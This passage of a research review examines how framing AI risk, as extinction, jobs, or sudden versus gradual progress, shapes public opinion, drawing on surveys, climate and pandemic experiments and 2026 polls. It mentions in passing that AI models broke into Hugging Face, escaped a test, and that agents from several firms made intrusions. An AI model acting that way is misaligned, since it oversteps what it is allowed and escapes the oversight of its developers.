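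*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 1,936 Americans in March 2020, before ChatGPT existed. Some read a sentence presenting AI as social progress, and others read a "Pandora's box" sentence saying it could "spell the end of humanity". Support for AI differed by only 0.17 standard deviations between the two groups, and neither group differed significantly from people who read no such sentence. Few participants would have used anything like a modern chatbot, so the study is mainly of historical interest.

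### Jobs and children

*From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) advises campaigners to talk about jobs and children instead of extinction. The team works at the Seismic Foundation, which studies public opinion on AI, Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations. They want governments to reduce catastrophic risks, but worry that warning about those risks directly has failed to build a movement.

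In an October 2025 survey, 1,063 Americans compared 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each person answered 15 questions. Each question displayed four of the messages, and the person picked the ones most and least likely to make them act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. Messages about jobs ranked first, closely followed by those about children. Existential risk ranked last overall, but fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

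This method is good at ranking messages because people can't call everything important, but it can't show that any message works. In its simplest form, a message's score is the number of times people chose it as best, minus the number of times they chose it as worst, divided by the number of times they saw it. Every question adds one "best" and one "worst", so if people see all the messages equally often, the scores always add up to zero. The jobs message would rank above the extinction message if they led 60% and 55% of people to sign a petition, but also if they led only 2% and 1% to sign. The study had no control group, and participants didn't have to sign anything.

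In the team's own focus groups, participants cared deeply about jobs but rarely connected the danger to politics, because they often thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. So although people ranked jobs as the theme most likely to make them act, many may respond by retraining rather than contacting their representative.

The ranking may also depend on how concrete the messages were. A story about a child harmed by a chatbot is easier to picture than a sentence about the end of humanity. In *If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid*, 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia read stories about harm from AI. All the stories raised concern, but those about an identifiable victim raised it more than those that relied on statistics, apparently because they were more vivid. Campaigners could also describe a catastrophe through one person's story,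 so extinction messages may have ranked low partly because of how people usually write about extinction.

Trippenbach and colleagues suggest that people avoid reminders of death, can't relate extinction to their own lives and underestimate exponential growth. They think the last of these makes scenarios of very rapid AI progress feel unrealistic and easy to dismiss. That would be a serious problem for anyone who describes AI progress as sudden, but the team acknowledges having no direct experimental evidence that these mechanisms apply to AI. The claim that people avoid reminders of death also fits poorly with the Oxford study, in which people who had read about catastrophe wanted to learn more.

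They hope everyday worries will lead to rules that also reduce catastrophic risk. Parents angry about chatbots might win mandatory safety testing, independent audits and liability for developers, and a regulator could later use the same powers against more dangerous systems. They admit that the anger might produce only age limits, which would do nothing about models like the ones that broke into Hugging Face, because those models had no users.

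### Telling people that humans are in charge

The FrameWorks Institute, an American nonprofit that studies how to talk about social issues, also prefers to move the conversation away from catastrophe. It recommends describing AI as a computer process that finds patterns in data, explaining that it is not conscious, and stressing that people design and control it.

FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* came out in 2026, but its survey of 7,867 American adults ran from July 2022 to March 2023, ending four months after ChatGPT's release. Participants read short texts about biased data, fairness, corporate power or the people behind AI, and a control group read nothing. None of the texts was about catastrophe. Texts explaining human involvement reduced agreement that AI doesn't need people by about 4% to 6%. Texts that compared AI to an echo of society's biases and also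 mentioned powerful interests led to a 6.5% improvement in understanding that biased AI does harm.

The institute asked participants whether they supported specific laws and whether they believed that government, companies or society could reduce bias in AI. Their answers would have been a useful test of efficacy, but the results the institute published in support of its advice cover only what people understood. They don't show that a better understanding of bias led anyone to support a law.

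The claim that FrameWorks Institute's definitions calm existential fears rests mostly on conversations with small groups. In interviews and focus groups, people who had said that AI might take over seemed reassured when they learned that it was not conscious. The institute counts this as progress because it turned the discussion to what people can control. But the reassurance is misplaced. Whether an AI system is conscious has little bearing on whether its developer can control it, and OpenAI's models did not have to be conscious to escape from a test.

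In December 2026, Nat Kendall-Taylor, who heads the institute, applied its approach to the speed of AI. *Better AI Starts With Better Framing of AI* (Kendall-Taylor, 2026) criticises two senators who had complained that Congress could not keep up with the technology. Kendall-Taylor thinks such remarks make AI seem unstoppable and its makers untouchable, so people give up on regulation before the debate starts. Utopian and apocalyptic stories have the same fault, in Kendall-Taylor's view, because both make the outcome sound inevitable.

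This argument about efficacy is plausible. If people believe that AI will always change faster than the law, *e* in the model above is close to zero, and no amount of fear will make a law look worthwhile. But the senators' complaint may still be true, and legislators who want faster procedures have to say that the present ones are slow. The institute's survey experiments did not compare messages about speed or inevitability, so they don't measure how much such remarks weaken support.

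### Worrying, ranking and acting

Much of the apparent conflict between these studies arises because they asked people to do different things. Suppose somebody rates their worry about war at 9 out of 10, unemployment at 8 and AI at 5. They read that AI could cause human extinction, and their worry about AI rises to 7. Hoes and Gilardi's method would detect a large effect. A pollster who asked the same person to rank the three issues would find no change, since AI is still last. If the person acts only on issues they rate 8 or higher, they wouldn't join a campaign about AI either.

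Hoes and Gilardi found that extinction warnings can raise concern, while Trippenbach and colleagues found that people who had to choose were more concerned about jobs. Both results could be right, because a warning can increase concern about extinction in someone who still worries more about jobs.

A warning about AI can also raise support for restrictions with little effect on personal choices, so a study that measures only those choices can miss its effect. In *Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents' educational decisions*, researchers told some parents that unrestricted use of AI tools could erode children's skills. This changed their beliefs about the effect on quantitative reasoning by 0.43 standard deviations. Their demand for the tools for their own children hardly changed, but their support for collective restrictions rose. One reason may be that a parent who gives up AI alone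 fears putting their own child at a disadvantage, while a rule would apply to everyone.

None of these studies provides good evidence about political action, because they mostly record what people said they believed, supported or would do. Few people followed through when Battiston and colleagues used petitions.

The audience also matters. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median estimate of existential risk from unimpeded AI development rose from 50% to 70% among people who attended a talk and discussion at Harvard. That is a much larger change than a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. But the attendees had chosen to spend an evening on the subject and already thought the risk was high, and the study had no control group. People who knew less about the subject beforehand changed their minds more, which suggests that a long discussion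 could also change newcomers' views if they attended one.

### Catastrophic does not mean sudden

The texts that participants read in these experiments mix warnings of extinction with descriptions of AI racing ahead, so the experiments don't separately test the effect of describing progress as sudden. The clearest example is *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026), in which Hou, Hao and colleagues mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms changes opinions. They found little or no effect. To check that reading could change opinions at all, they gave 97 people excerpts from articles about the dangers of AI, which did change their views substantially. One excerpt mentioned "rapid and unpredictable progression", a power that might soon rival nuclear weapons, and a ticking clock. Readers may have reacted to the speed, the unpredictability, the destruction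 or the urgent tone.

The Oxford study is slightly more informative. All three of its articles described AI as advancing rapidly, so speed can't easily explain why the fearful one raised perceived risk more than the hopeful one. The difference must come from how the articles treated the danger or some other feature of the writing. But speed may have contributed to the gap between the control group and the groups that read the articles.

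These studies therefore imply that describing progress as sudden would probably raise worry if the message included a catastrophe, but they don't show what suddenness itself would add. It could raise support for some policies and lower it for others, depending on whether people think each would work. People who expect a jump that nothing can prepare them for may see little point in audits or resilience, but more point in stopping before the jump. Describing progress as gradual might make safety rules look more workable and a pause less necessary.

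Researchers could test this by varying the harm and its suddenness separately, and by giving the same final date in every text.

| Harm | Gradual version | Sudden version |
|---|---|---|
| Lost jobs | AI takes over a few more office tasks each year until most clerks are out of work | Offices change little for years, then one new system replaces most clerks within months |
| Lost control | People hand AI a few more decisions each year until they can't take them back | Developers keep control for years, then one new system escapes it within days |

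If each participant read one text, the researchers could compare everyone who read a sudden version with everyone who read a gradual one. With 2,400 people, 1,200 in each group, they would have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of about 0.11 standard deviations. The researchers should ask separately about support for a pause and for a regulator, and whether participants think each would work. If describing progress as sudden frightens people but also makes them feel helpless, support for the pause should rise more than support for the regulator.

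## Experiments that show one trend as smooth or as a break

No one appears to have published an experiment in which one group was told that AI will progress gradually and another that it will progress suddenly, with the date and the harm kept the same. The closest experiments instead varied the date (Menon and Zhang), the kind of harm (Hoes and Gilardi), or the tone (Bingaman and colleagues).

The best available evidence comes from research on climate change and the coronavirus, because researchers there can accurately describe the same trend in more than one way. For example, they can present warming winters as a rise of a fraction of a degree each decade, or as a record of whether a lake froze each year.

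### A lake that stops freezing

Liu, Snell and colleagues (2025), in *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*, showed 799 Americans the climate record of an invented town where people skate on the lake in winter. About half saw a graph of the average winter temperature from 1939 to 2019. The rest saw a graph showing whether the lake froze each winter. The researchers generated the graphs in pairs with equally strong trends and built no sudden change into any of them.

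People who saw the freeze record rated the impact of climate change on the town at 7.5 out of 10, compared with 6.6 for people who saw temperatures. The difference is 0.40 standard deviations, which is large for such a small change in presentation. The first group also thought the town had warmed more, although they had seen no temperatures.

The result held up with real records from five lakes, where the difference was 0.49 standard deviations among 235 people, and when the researchers drew a trendline through the temperatures to make the warming obvious. In another version, a control group that saw no climate data gave lower ratings than both other groups, so the temperature graph did raise concern, though less than the other data did.

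Liu and colleagues think the freeze record creates an illusion of a sudden shift. They asked another 392 people whether they saw a point where the data departed sharply from the usual pattern. Of those shown the freeze record, 73% said yes, compared with 56% of those shown temperatures. People who saw a break also rated the impact of climate change higher.

A lake might freeze in nine winters out of ten in the 1940s and in one out of ten in the 2010s. A yearly record would start as almost all "froze" and end as almost all "did not freeze", so anyone looking for a turning point would find one in the mixed years between. On a temperature graph, the same slow change would be harder to distinguish from the usual variation between winters.

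The researchers made this precise with a statistical model that assumes the data changed once and calculates the probability that the change happened in each year. The probability was concentrated around a few years for the freeze records and spread out for the temperatures. Because the model always places a break somewhere, it is better at explaining why people agreed on when the lake changed than why they saw a sudden change at all.

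The illusion probably accounts for only part of the effect. The ratings in the last experiment imply that the freeze record raised perceived impact by about 0.74 points. It led 17 percentage points more people to see a break, and those who saw one gave ratings 0.7 to 1.0 points higher. Even if seeing a break caused that whole difference, the illusion would add at most

*0.17 × 1.0 = 0.17 points*

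or less than a quarter of the total. The true share could be larger, because a yes-or-no question is a crude way to measure how abrupt something looks. But a frozen lake is also easier to picture than an average temperature, and people may care more about losing their skating. Liu and colleagues acknowledge such explanations. When they relabelled the same data "above 29°F" and "below 29°F", the duller labels weakened the effect where the trend was unclear, but made little difference where it was clear.

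They did not ask about climate policy or give anyone a chance to act. They suggest that their findings explain the popularity of "warming stripes", blue and red bars that show the world's temperature history. *Know Your Stripes* (Dawson, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested the stripes on British adults and found that they did not change how risky people thought climate change was, and made people less willing to take steps such as flying less. The stripes come in many shades, so this isn't a direct test of a yes-or-no graph, but it is a good reason not to assume that a striking picture makes people act.

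### Warnings of a tipping point

Climate scientists warn of sudden change when they describe tipping points, the thresholds past which a change such as the melting of an ice sheet starts to sustain itself. Liu and colleagues did not give anyone such a warning.

In the absence of an AI study, the closest experiment is a German one on climate change, published in the journal Climatic Change in 2022. In June and July 2020 the researchers recruited 398 people online, of whom 381 passed the attention checks. One group read that temperatures would rise constantly if emissions stayed the same. Another read that there would be abrupt changes once warming passed certain thresholds. Both texts ended with the same warning that the changes might exceed what civilisation could adapt to, and neither gave a date. Each of these groups then watched an animated line rise, either straight or in an accelerating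 curve. A third group read only general facts about climate change, and a fourth read nothing.

Those who had read about thresholds understood the message, rating abrupt changes as more likely than other readers did (5.57 compared with 4.81 on a seven-point scale). But they did not consider climate change riskier, more catastrophic or harder to control. They also felt no more helpless, although critics of tipping-point warnings had feared they would.

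The researchers also measured behaviour: participants could enter a draw for a €50 voucher and pledge part of it to an environmental group. Those who had read either forecast pledged about €7 more than those who had read nothing, but it made no difference whether the forecast was smooth or abrupt.

This is good evidence against a large effect, at least among people like these, but weaker evidence against a small one. With about 95 people in each group, the study had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.41 standard deviations, about the size of the lake effect. Most participants were also worried before they started, and those who read nothing were just as worried as everyone else. The average was 6.3 on a seven-point scale of negative feelings about climate change, which left little room for any text to raise it.

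In *Missing the (tipping) point*, Nadeau, Milkoreit and colleagues (2024) report a larger test, run with 851 Norwegians in late 2022. Some participants read about tipping points and others about climate change in general. Afterwards, the tipping-point group was more concerned by 0.14 standard deviations, or about 0.08 after adjusting for how concerned participants had been beforehand. The researchers call the effect "very small".

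Even that may have little to do with suddenness. The text Nadeau and colleagues gave the first group opened with a warning of "climate disasters that cannot be undone" and went on to describe domino effects. Of the 153 participants who had tried to give an example of a tipping point before reading anything, 46 mentioned that the change would be hard to reverse, while only eight mentioned that it would speed up. The researchers suggest that people may worry more about losing something permanently than about losing it quickly.

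The same could be true of AI. The loss of control that Pachocki and Amodei warn about is frightening largely because people might never get control back. A campaigner could say that without taking a position on whether progress will be smooth.

Dramatizing a sudden change may make it seem less likely. Bellamy (2023) describes a study of 404 people who saw *The Day After Tomorrow*, a film in which an Atlantic current shuts down and the climate collapses. They became more concerned about climate change but thought that abrupt changes were less likely and further away. Perhaps the film persuaded them that the problem was serious but also led them to associate sudden collapse with fiction. People who hear about a sudden takeover by AI may make the same association, because they have seen many films about it.

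### Extending a curve in a straight line

Exponential growth bias is the tendency to predict that a quantity will grow by a constant amount when it is actually multiplying. Suppose 1,000 people have a virus today and 2,000 will have it in three days. Someone who expects another 1,000 cases every three days will predict 6,000 cases on day 15, but if the number keeps doubling, there will be 32,000.

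*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) attributes much of the public's lack of alarm about AI to this bias, and *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) suggests that AI may be another case of people failing to understand exponential growth. Neither tests the idea, but psychologists were able to test a similar one during the pandemic.

*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three studies of Americans in the second half of March 2020, when cases were rising very fast. In the first, people guessed how many cases there had been on each of the past five days. They guessed too many for the early days and too few for the later ones, so they underestimated the growth, by 46%. Conservatives underestimated it more than liberals did.

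In the second study, half the participants read a short correction saying that cases were doubling every three days and that many people wrongly imagine a steady increase. Compared with the other participants, they made guesses closer to the real curve and supported social distancing more. A difference that large would arise about 2% of the time if the correction had no effect.

The third study is more informative because everyone received the same current case count and doubling time. Some people then estimated the number of cases 15 days ahead directly, while others worked towards it in three-day steps. The second group's final estimates were 173% higher, and they were more supportive of distancing and a lockdown. The evidence for this was about as strong as in the second study.

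*Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti‐Corona Measures*, a later study in Germany, also reports that teaching people about exponential growth reduced the bias and increased approval of distancing rules. Banerjee, Bhattacharya and Majumdar (2020), in *Exponential-growth prediction bias and compliance with safety measures*, found that people made smaller errors when they saw past cases as plain numbers instead of a graph. If the same is true of AI, forecasters' charts may be a poor way to convey how fast it is improving.

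Correcting this bias differs from describing a trend as sudden, because the curve stays smooth. The correction changed how many cases people expected, and people who saw the freeze record thought the town had warmed more. In both experiments, people came to believe in a bigger change, and their concern or support for action rose. The German readers expected a more abrupt change but apparently not a worse one, and their concern did not change. Suddenness may therefore worry people mainly when it makes them expect more harm. These experiments differ in too many ways to establish that, but a study about AI could easily test it.

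### From lakes and viruses to AI

Lammers and colleagues could tell people the true doubling time, but even that held only for a while. The United States had about 200,000 cases by the end of March 2020. If cases had kept doubling every three days, the whole population would have caught the virus in about a month. Growth slowed long before then, partly because people stayed apart.

Even experts disagree about the shape of AI progress, so there is no agreed curve to correct people towards. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews with AI researchers about systems that automate AI research. In 17 of the interviews, the researchers raised the fear that AI would advance faster than people could understand or control it, but one who was less worried said that it "seems much more gradual". Correcting the public's straight-line thinking about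 AI may therefore only replace one forecast with another.

*Why They Disagree* (2025) maps the reasoning of public speakers on AI, some of whom argue, much as OpenAI did, that gradual progress gives people time to add safeguards. Hardly anyone makes that kind of argument about slow warming. People who hear that AI is progressing gradually may conclude that somebody is in control of it, so the framing could reassure them even though it did not reassure the Germans.

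A forecast of a sudden jump in AI would also be new to most Americans, whereas the German participants had probably heard about climate tipping points many times. In a poll by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for stricter limits on AI, few Americans thought that expert-level AI would quickly lead to superhuman AI. An unfamiliar message may change more minds, but it also gives people more reason to disbelieve it.

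A jump in AI could also bring benefits, such as new medicines years earlier, while almost nobody gains when a lake stops freezing. A forecast of sudden progress might make some people more frightened and others more hopeful, and an average of their responses would hide both effects.

Who describes the trend may matter most. The people who looked at the lake graphs were not being sold anything, but listeners may suspect an AI company's chief executive of promoting a product, whether by offering reassurance that progress is smooth or by hyping a
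coming jump. GovAI's *What does the public think about AI*, a review of opinion research, finds only low to moderate trust in technology companies to manage AI well. Distrust could weaken whatever a company says, but it could also make a warning more convincing, because the company seems to be admitting something that hurts it. Golin and Rauh found that the source of a forecast made no clear difference, but neither of their sources had anything to sell.

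### An experiment that would settle the question

A cheap first step would be to copy the lake experiment. Researchers could take one record of the longest software task that AI can finish and show some people the length in hours, and others only whether AI could yet finish a task as long as a full working week. Both groups would see accurate data about the past, so nobody would have to predict anything. With 1,600 people, they would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.14 standard deviations, about a third of the effect that Liu and colleagues found.

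The larger question is how people respond to forecasts. To test this, researchers should have all participants read about the same harm, such as AI taking over office jobs, and separately vary whether the change is smooth or sudden, how long it takes, and who predicts it. The change could take ten years or thirty, and the speaker could be the head of an AI company or a university researcher with no stake in one. People in both positions have predicted both smooth and sudden change, so the texts could use genuine statements, and researchers could tell participants afterwards that experts disagree.

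The shape of a trend is the hardest of these to vary on its own. If a gradual change and a sudden one finish on the same date, the gradual one does more damage before then. Moving the jump to the halfway point evens out the damage, but the sudden change is then complete much sooner. No single comparison can hold both the damage and the finish date constant, so the experiment needs two sudden versions. The table gives the share of today's office jobs that AI has taken over in the ten-year texts.

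| Version | After 4 years | After 6 years | After 10 years | Average over the decade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual | 40% | 60% | 100% | 50% |
| Jump halfway | 0% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| Jump at the end | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

If both sudden versions worried people more than the gradual one, neither the finishing date nor the damage along the way could explain the difference. If only the halfway jump worried them more, they might be reacting to the earlier finish. The researchers should also ask readers how much total harm they expect, to test whether suddenness worries people only because it makes the change seem bigger.

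Combining three shapes, two speeds and two speakers gives twelve texts. With 7,500 participants, each shape would have 2,500 readers, enough for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.08 standard deviations, the size that Nadeau and colleagues found after their adjustment. It is harder to test whether people react differently to a jump when a chief executive describes it, because the speaker's effect on their reaction to the shape would have to be about twice as large to have the same chance of being detected.

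The experiment also needs to measure behaviour. *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* found that six messages changed several attitudes by 1 to 4 percentage points, but none increased donations. A petition would be a poor measure, since only about 3% of Battiston and colleagues' participants signed one. At that rate, even with 2,500 readers per version, the researchers could expect to detect a difference only if one version raised signatures by half, to 4.5%.

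The German voucher is better because two-thirds of participants pledged something and the amounts varied. An AI version could let people keep a $50 prize or give part of it to a group campaigning for either stricter safety rules or faster development. If pledges varied as much as they did in Germany, 2,500 readers for each trend shape would be enough to detect an average difference of about $1.70. Pledges to the faster-development group would also show whether a forecast of sudden progress makes some readers want AI to arrive sooner.

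## How the public, employees and officials responded in 2026

Events in September 2026 were a rough substitute for such an experiment, though without a control group. On 6 September Pachocki warned that nobody was prepared for a continued rapid rise in machine intelligence. Two days later Jacob Coxon publicly resigned from Anthropic, and by the end of the week Amodei had called for a slowdown. Americans who followed the news heard several insiders say, within days of each other, that AI was advancing fast and could cause a catastrophe.

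If such warnings change opinion, polls taken before and after them should differ. But even a clear difference would not show how much describing progress as sudden affected opinion, because the warnings were about both speed and danger.

### Polls before and after the warnings

*Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compares five national polls from 2026, in which between 55% and 77% of Americans said that AI was moving too fast or that companies should slow down or stop. Only the Fox News poll came before the warnings. Other early results come from Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), a YouGov poll in early May (YouGov, 2026) and another three weeks later (YouGov, 2026).

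| Timing | Pollster and dates | People | Question | Too fast, or slow down or stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Fox News, 23–26 January | Registered voters | Is "the use of artificial intelligence" moving too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 59% |
| Before | Pew Research Center, 17–23 February | Adults | Is AI advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 63% |
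| Before | YouGov, 9–11 May | Adults | Is AI development moving too fast, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 71% |
| Before | YouGov, 29 May–1 June | Adults | Is AI advancing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace? | 65% |
| After | CBS News/YouGov, 16–18 September | Adults | What should US companies do about "the speed of A.I. research and development"? | 55% |
| After | Quinnipiac University, 24–27 September | Adults | Should companies stop or slow down "until their safety can be evaluated", keep the current pace or speed up? | 77% |
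| After | AP-NORC, 24–28 September | Adults | Is AI technology in the US "developing too fast", not fast enough or at about the right pace? | 64% |
| After | The Economist/YouGov, 2–5 October | Registered voters | Is AI "advancing too quickly or too slowly"? | 71% |

YouGov's polls from the start of June and from October make the closest comparison. The share saying "too quickly" rose from 65% to 71%, but that is weak evidence of a real change. The October figure covers only registered voters and has a margin of error of 3.4 points. If the June poll had the same margin, the margin for the difference between them would be

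*√(3.4² + 3.4²) ≈ 4.8 points*

YouGov's figure had also fallen by six points during May, with no reassuring news to explain it. Much of this movement comes from changes in the share of people with no opinion, which was almost zero in early May, about 12% in June and 7% in October. Among people with an opinion, the share saying AI was moving too fast was 71% in early May, 74% in June and 76% in October, so the rise since June shrinks to two or three points.

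Comparing results from different pollsters is even less reliable. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported AP-NORC's figure of 64% in October, close to Pew's 63% from February. But 16% of Pew's participants were unsure, and almost none of AP-NORC's were. Excluding the unsure raises Pew's February figure to 75% and AP-NORC's September figure to 65%. Differences between the surveys are a likelier explanation for this gap than Americans growing calmer after the warnings.

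CBS News and Quinnipiac polled people about the pace of AI development about a week apart. CBS News offered the options without a reason, and 37% chose to keep the current pace. Quinnipiac gave a reason for slowing down, that someone should first evaluate the systems' safety, and only 14% chose the current pace. Most participants in the CBS News poll still worried about AI models acting on their own to harm people (*Will AI harm humans?*, 2026). The gap between the polls suggests that many people will support a slowdown if they know what it is for, though the two pollsters may also have reached different kinds of people.

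Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also has the best repeated question. It found that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, a share that had barely changed since March. This is evidence against the idea that the warnings made people more negative about AI in general. It is weaker evidence about fear of catastrophe, because someone can find a chatbot useful every day and still worry about what later systems will do.

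Differences in question wording make it hard to tell from polls whether fear of human extinction from AI grew during 2026. Around the start of June, 22% of Americans agreed with a statement adapted from Yudkowsky, that if anybody builds superintelligence, everyone on Earth will die. In a survey of voters that began the same week, 27% said that AI was likely to cause human extinction. By late September, 73% told Quinnipiac that they were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. A person who puts the chance of extinction at 5% could answer "no" to the first two questions and "yes" to Quinnipiac's without having changed their mind.

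### What else changed

YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on a poll from 18 to 21 September, describes growing alarm. That alarm can't be attributed to the developers' warnings, because at least three other things could have caused it.

OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face in July, and Hendrix also lists intrusions by agents from Anthropic and Meta. Such break-ins may frighten people more than the essay does, and may also make the essay more frightening. Polls can't separate these effects, especially since Amodei used the July incident in his argument.

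With the midterm elections approaching, Americans' views also seem to have split by party. Between YouGov's June and October polls, the share of Democrats saying that AI was advancing too quickly rose from 71% to 82%, while the share of Republicans fell from 66% to 59%. The figures for each party are less certain than the totals. Warnings alone would not explain why Republicans became less worried, but politics might, because Trump rejected a slowdown and Democrats attacked him for it. If voters followed their party, they could have reacted differently to the same warning.

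A longer comparison shows a similar split. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, concern about that outcome rose from 42% to 61% among liberals between 2023 and 2026 but hardly changed among conservatives (45% to 44%). Because this comparison covers three years, the split cannot be attributed to one week in September.

Fear of losing work was rising as well. *Americans Cool Toward AI* (Gallup, 2026), based on a survey taken before the September warnings, found that 79% of respondents expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs over ten years, up from 73% in 2025. The share who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 31% to 39% overall, and from 36% to 47% among adults under 30. *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (McClain and Park, 2026) also reported rising concern among young adults in August. Worry would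 therefore probably have kept growing that autumn even if Pachocki and Amodei had written nothing.

YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* reported growing worry in the week of the warnings. This rise is harder to attribute to American politics, because Britain had no midterm elections. But Britons read about the same break-ins and also have jobs to lose, and either could also explain the rise.

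A survey already under way on 8 September would be much better evidence. People who answered on the 7th and on the 9th would all have known about the Hugging Face incident and lived through the same election campaign. If the two groups were otherwise alike, a sudden difference between them would probably come from the news in between. That difference would still be the combined effect of everything people read that week, including reports that reminded them of the break-in.

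### Worry and political priority

Concern about AI does not necessarily make it a political priority. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) describes a survey of 3,008 registered voters from late May and early June. In the survey, 27% of voters thought extinction likely, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters, and more than nine in ten of those who thought extinction likely, expected extinction but ranked other issues higher.

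The title's "don't care" is too harsh. Voters may see nothing a politician can do about AI, whereas a candidate can promise to lower petrol prices. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver interviewed by the Associated Press for Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026), fears that self-driving lorries will take his job and said, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it". Neither party is an obvious choice for voters on AI, either. In AP-NORC's poll, 39% trusted neither party to handle it well, a larger share than trusted the Democrats or the Republicans.

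The September warnings did not obviously change AI's low rank. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reported a poll of 1,502 registered voters that month. Half said AI was moving too fast, but AI ranked last of 13 issues. A group founded by Alex Bores, whose failed run for Congress the AI industry had opposed, commissioned the poll. The group would have preferred AI to rank near the top, so its sponsorship is no reason to doubt the result.

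### Do people have to expect a jump?

Most Americans supported safeguards before September, apparently without expecting a sudden leap in AI. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), Bryson Gillette's survey of 2,000 adults for the Future of Life Institute, found that nearly three-quarters supported slow, heavily regulated development. Just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until developers prove that advanced AI is safe. Few thought expert-level AI would quickly lead to superhuman AI, so most people who wanted slow development must have had some other reason.

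Participants had read that many AI researchers thought this transition could take months or weeks, but most were unconvinced. Menon and Zhang's readers seem to have been similarly unconvinced by the date 2026. This is a problem for anyone whose case for regulation depends on persuading the public that a jump is coming, though it is less of a problem for regulation itself.

Another poll by YouGov (2026), from the spring, suggests that many people expect little progress of any kind. YouGov asked 1,099 Americans how AI compared with professionals at various tasks and how it would compare in ten years.

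| Task | AI is better than professionals now | AI will be better in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Translating languages | 47% | 45% |
| Creating software | 34% | 37% |
| Conducting scientific research | 26% | 28% |
| Diagnosing medical conditions | 22% | 31% |
| Driving cars | 14% | 22% |
| Judging court cases | 10% | 13% |

Anyone who expected AI to improve rapidly or suddenly should have given much higher forecasts. But 75% of the same sample wanted more regulation of AI, and 48% wanted much more. Only 37% expected AI to be better than professional programmers in ten years, so at least 38% wanted more regulation without expecting even that.

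The polls show that people can support safeguards without expecting a sudden jump in AI progress. Expecting one might make people more supportive, or willing to give up more for safeguards, but the polls don't show whether it would.

General support is also easy to express. In Bryson Gillette's survey, the most popular approaches included regulating AI like medicines and regulating it like software, although regulators treat the two very differently. Many people may simply have approved of anything called regulation. Quinnipiac's question was a slightly stronger test because it mentioned a drawback, and 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development". When support is already that high, a warning can't raise it much, so researchers who want to measure a message's effect should ask about policies that divide people.

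Perceived risk may depend more on how unpredictable AI seems than on whether progress is sudden. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) surveyed 14,239 people in seven countries in December 2025. In a conjoint experiment, participants chose between pairs of invented policies whose features varied at random. They were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a policy that put safety first than one that put innovation first. This preference was stronger among people who considered AI's effects on society unpredictable.

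That last result is a correlation, because the researchers randomised the policies, not the participants' beliefs. A change can also be unpredictable without being sudden, since slow changes can have effects that nobody foresees. Still, the result suggests that campaigners could, without forecasting a jump, test the message that even AI's developers do not know what their next system will do.

### People who build AI

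Employees of AI companies did more to start the September debate than to respond to it. In July, more than 1,300 of them appealed for a government able to pace automated AI research, and Coxon resigned before Amodei published his essay. *We're living in an AI twilight zone* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) describes Coxon as a low-level employee who had been at Anthropic for four months. Yet his posts drew 142 million views on X and dominated the national conversation.

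Amodei and others had given similar warnings for years, but VandeHei and Allen think Coxon's tone and timing drew a strong reaction. His position may have mattered too. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, who still profit from selling AI when they warn about it. Listeners can't easily dismiss a warning as marketing when it comes from a researcher who gave up a salary by quitting. This is only a plausible guess, since nobody randomly varied who delivered the message, and views on X measure attention rather than agreement.

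We don't know whether public descriptions of AI influence the people who build it. Employees work with new models weeks before anyone else sees them, so they may be reacting to the models rather than to what their executives write. VandeHei and Allen describe an Anthropic employee who watches AI improve all day and is sometimes spooked by it, which fits that explanation. To show that the September essays changed employees' minds, researchers would need to survey the same employees before and after publication, ideally including some who had not read the essays.

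Resignations and open letters also show only one side of opinion, because employees who are content with their company's pace have little reason to publish a letter. In Bryson Gillette's survey, 52% of people who work in AI or machine learning supported unrestricted development, the highest share of any group reported. Even more of them supported heavily regulated development, so some must have supported both. These respondents are a small part of a national sample, and most probably don't work at companies such as OpenAI or Anthropic. We can't infer from their answers what staff at those companies think, but the answers are a reason not to treat Coxon as typical of everyone in the field.

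### Workers and managers elsewhere

Workers in other industries worry more about the economy than about their own work. In YouGov's spring poll, 64% of Americans expected AI to reduce the number of jobs in the country. Among workers, 41% expected cuts in their own industry, and 36% were at least somewhat concerned about losing their job, hours or pay.

*Managers as Gatekeepers in the Age of AI* (Merritt, Dominski and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey experiment conducted in November 2025 with about 2,000 managers in the United States and Britain. Each manager watched one of three videos, all about two minutes long, with the same narrator and a similar style. One summarised evidence that AI raises productivity, another evidence that it replaces labour, and a control video gave neutral facts about AI companies. The managers then answered questions about their plans.

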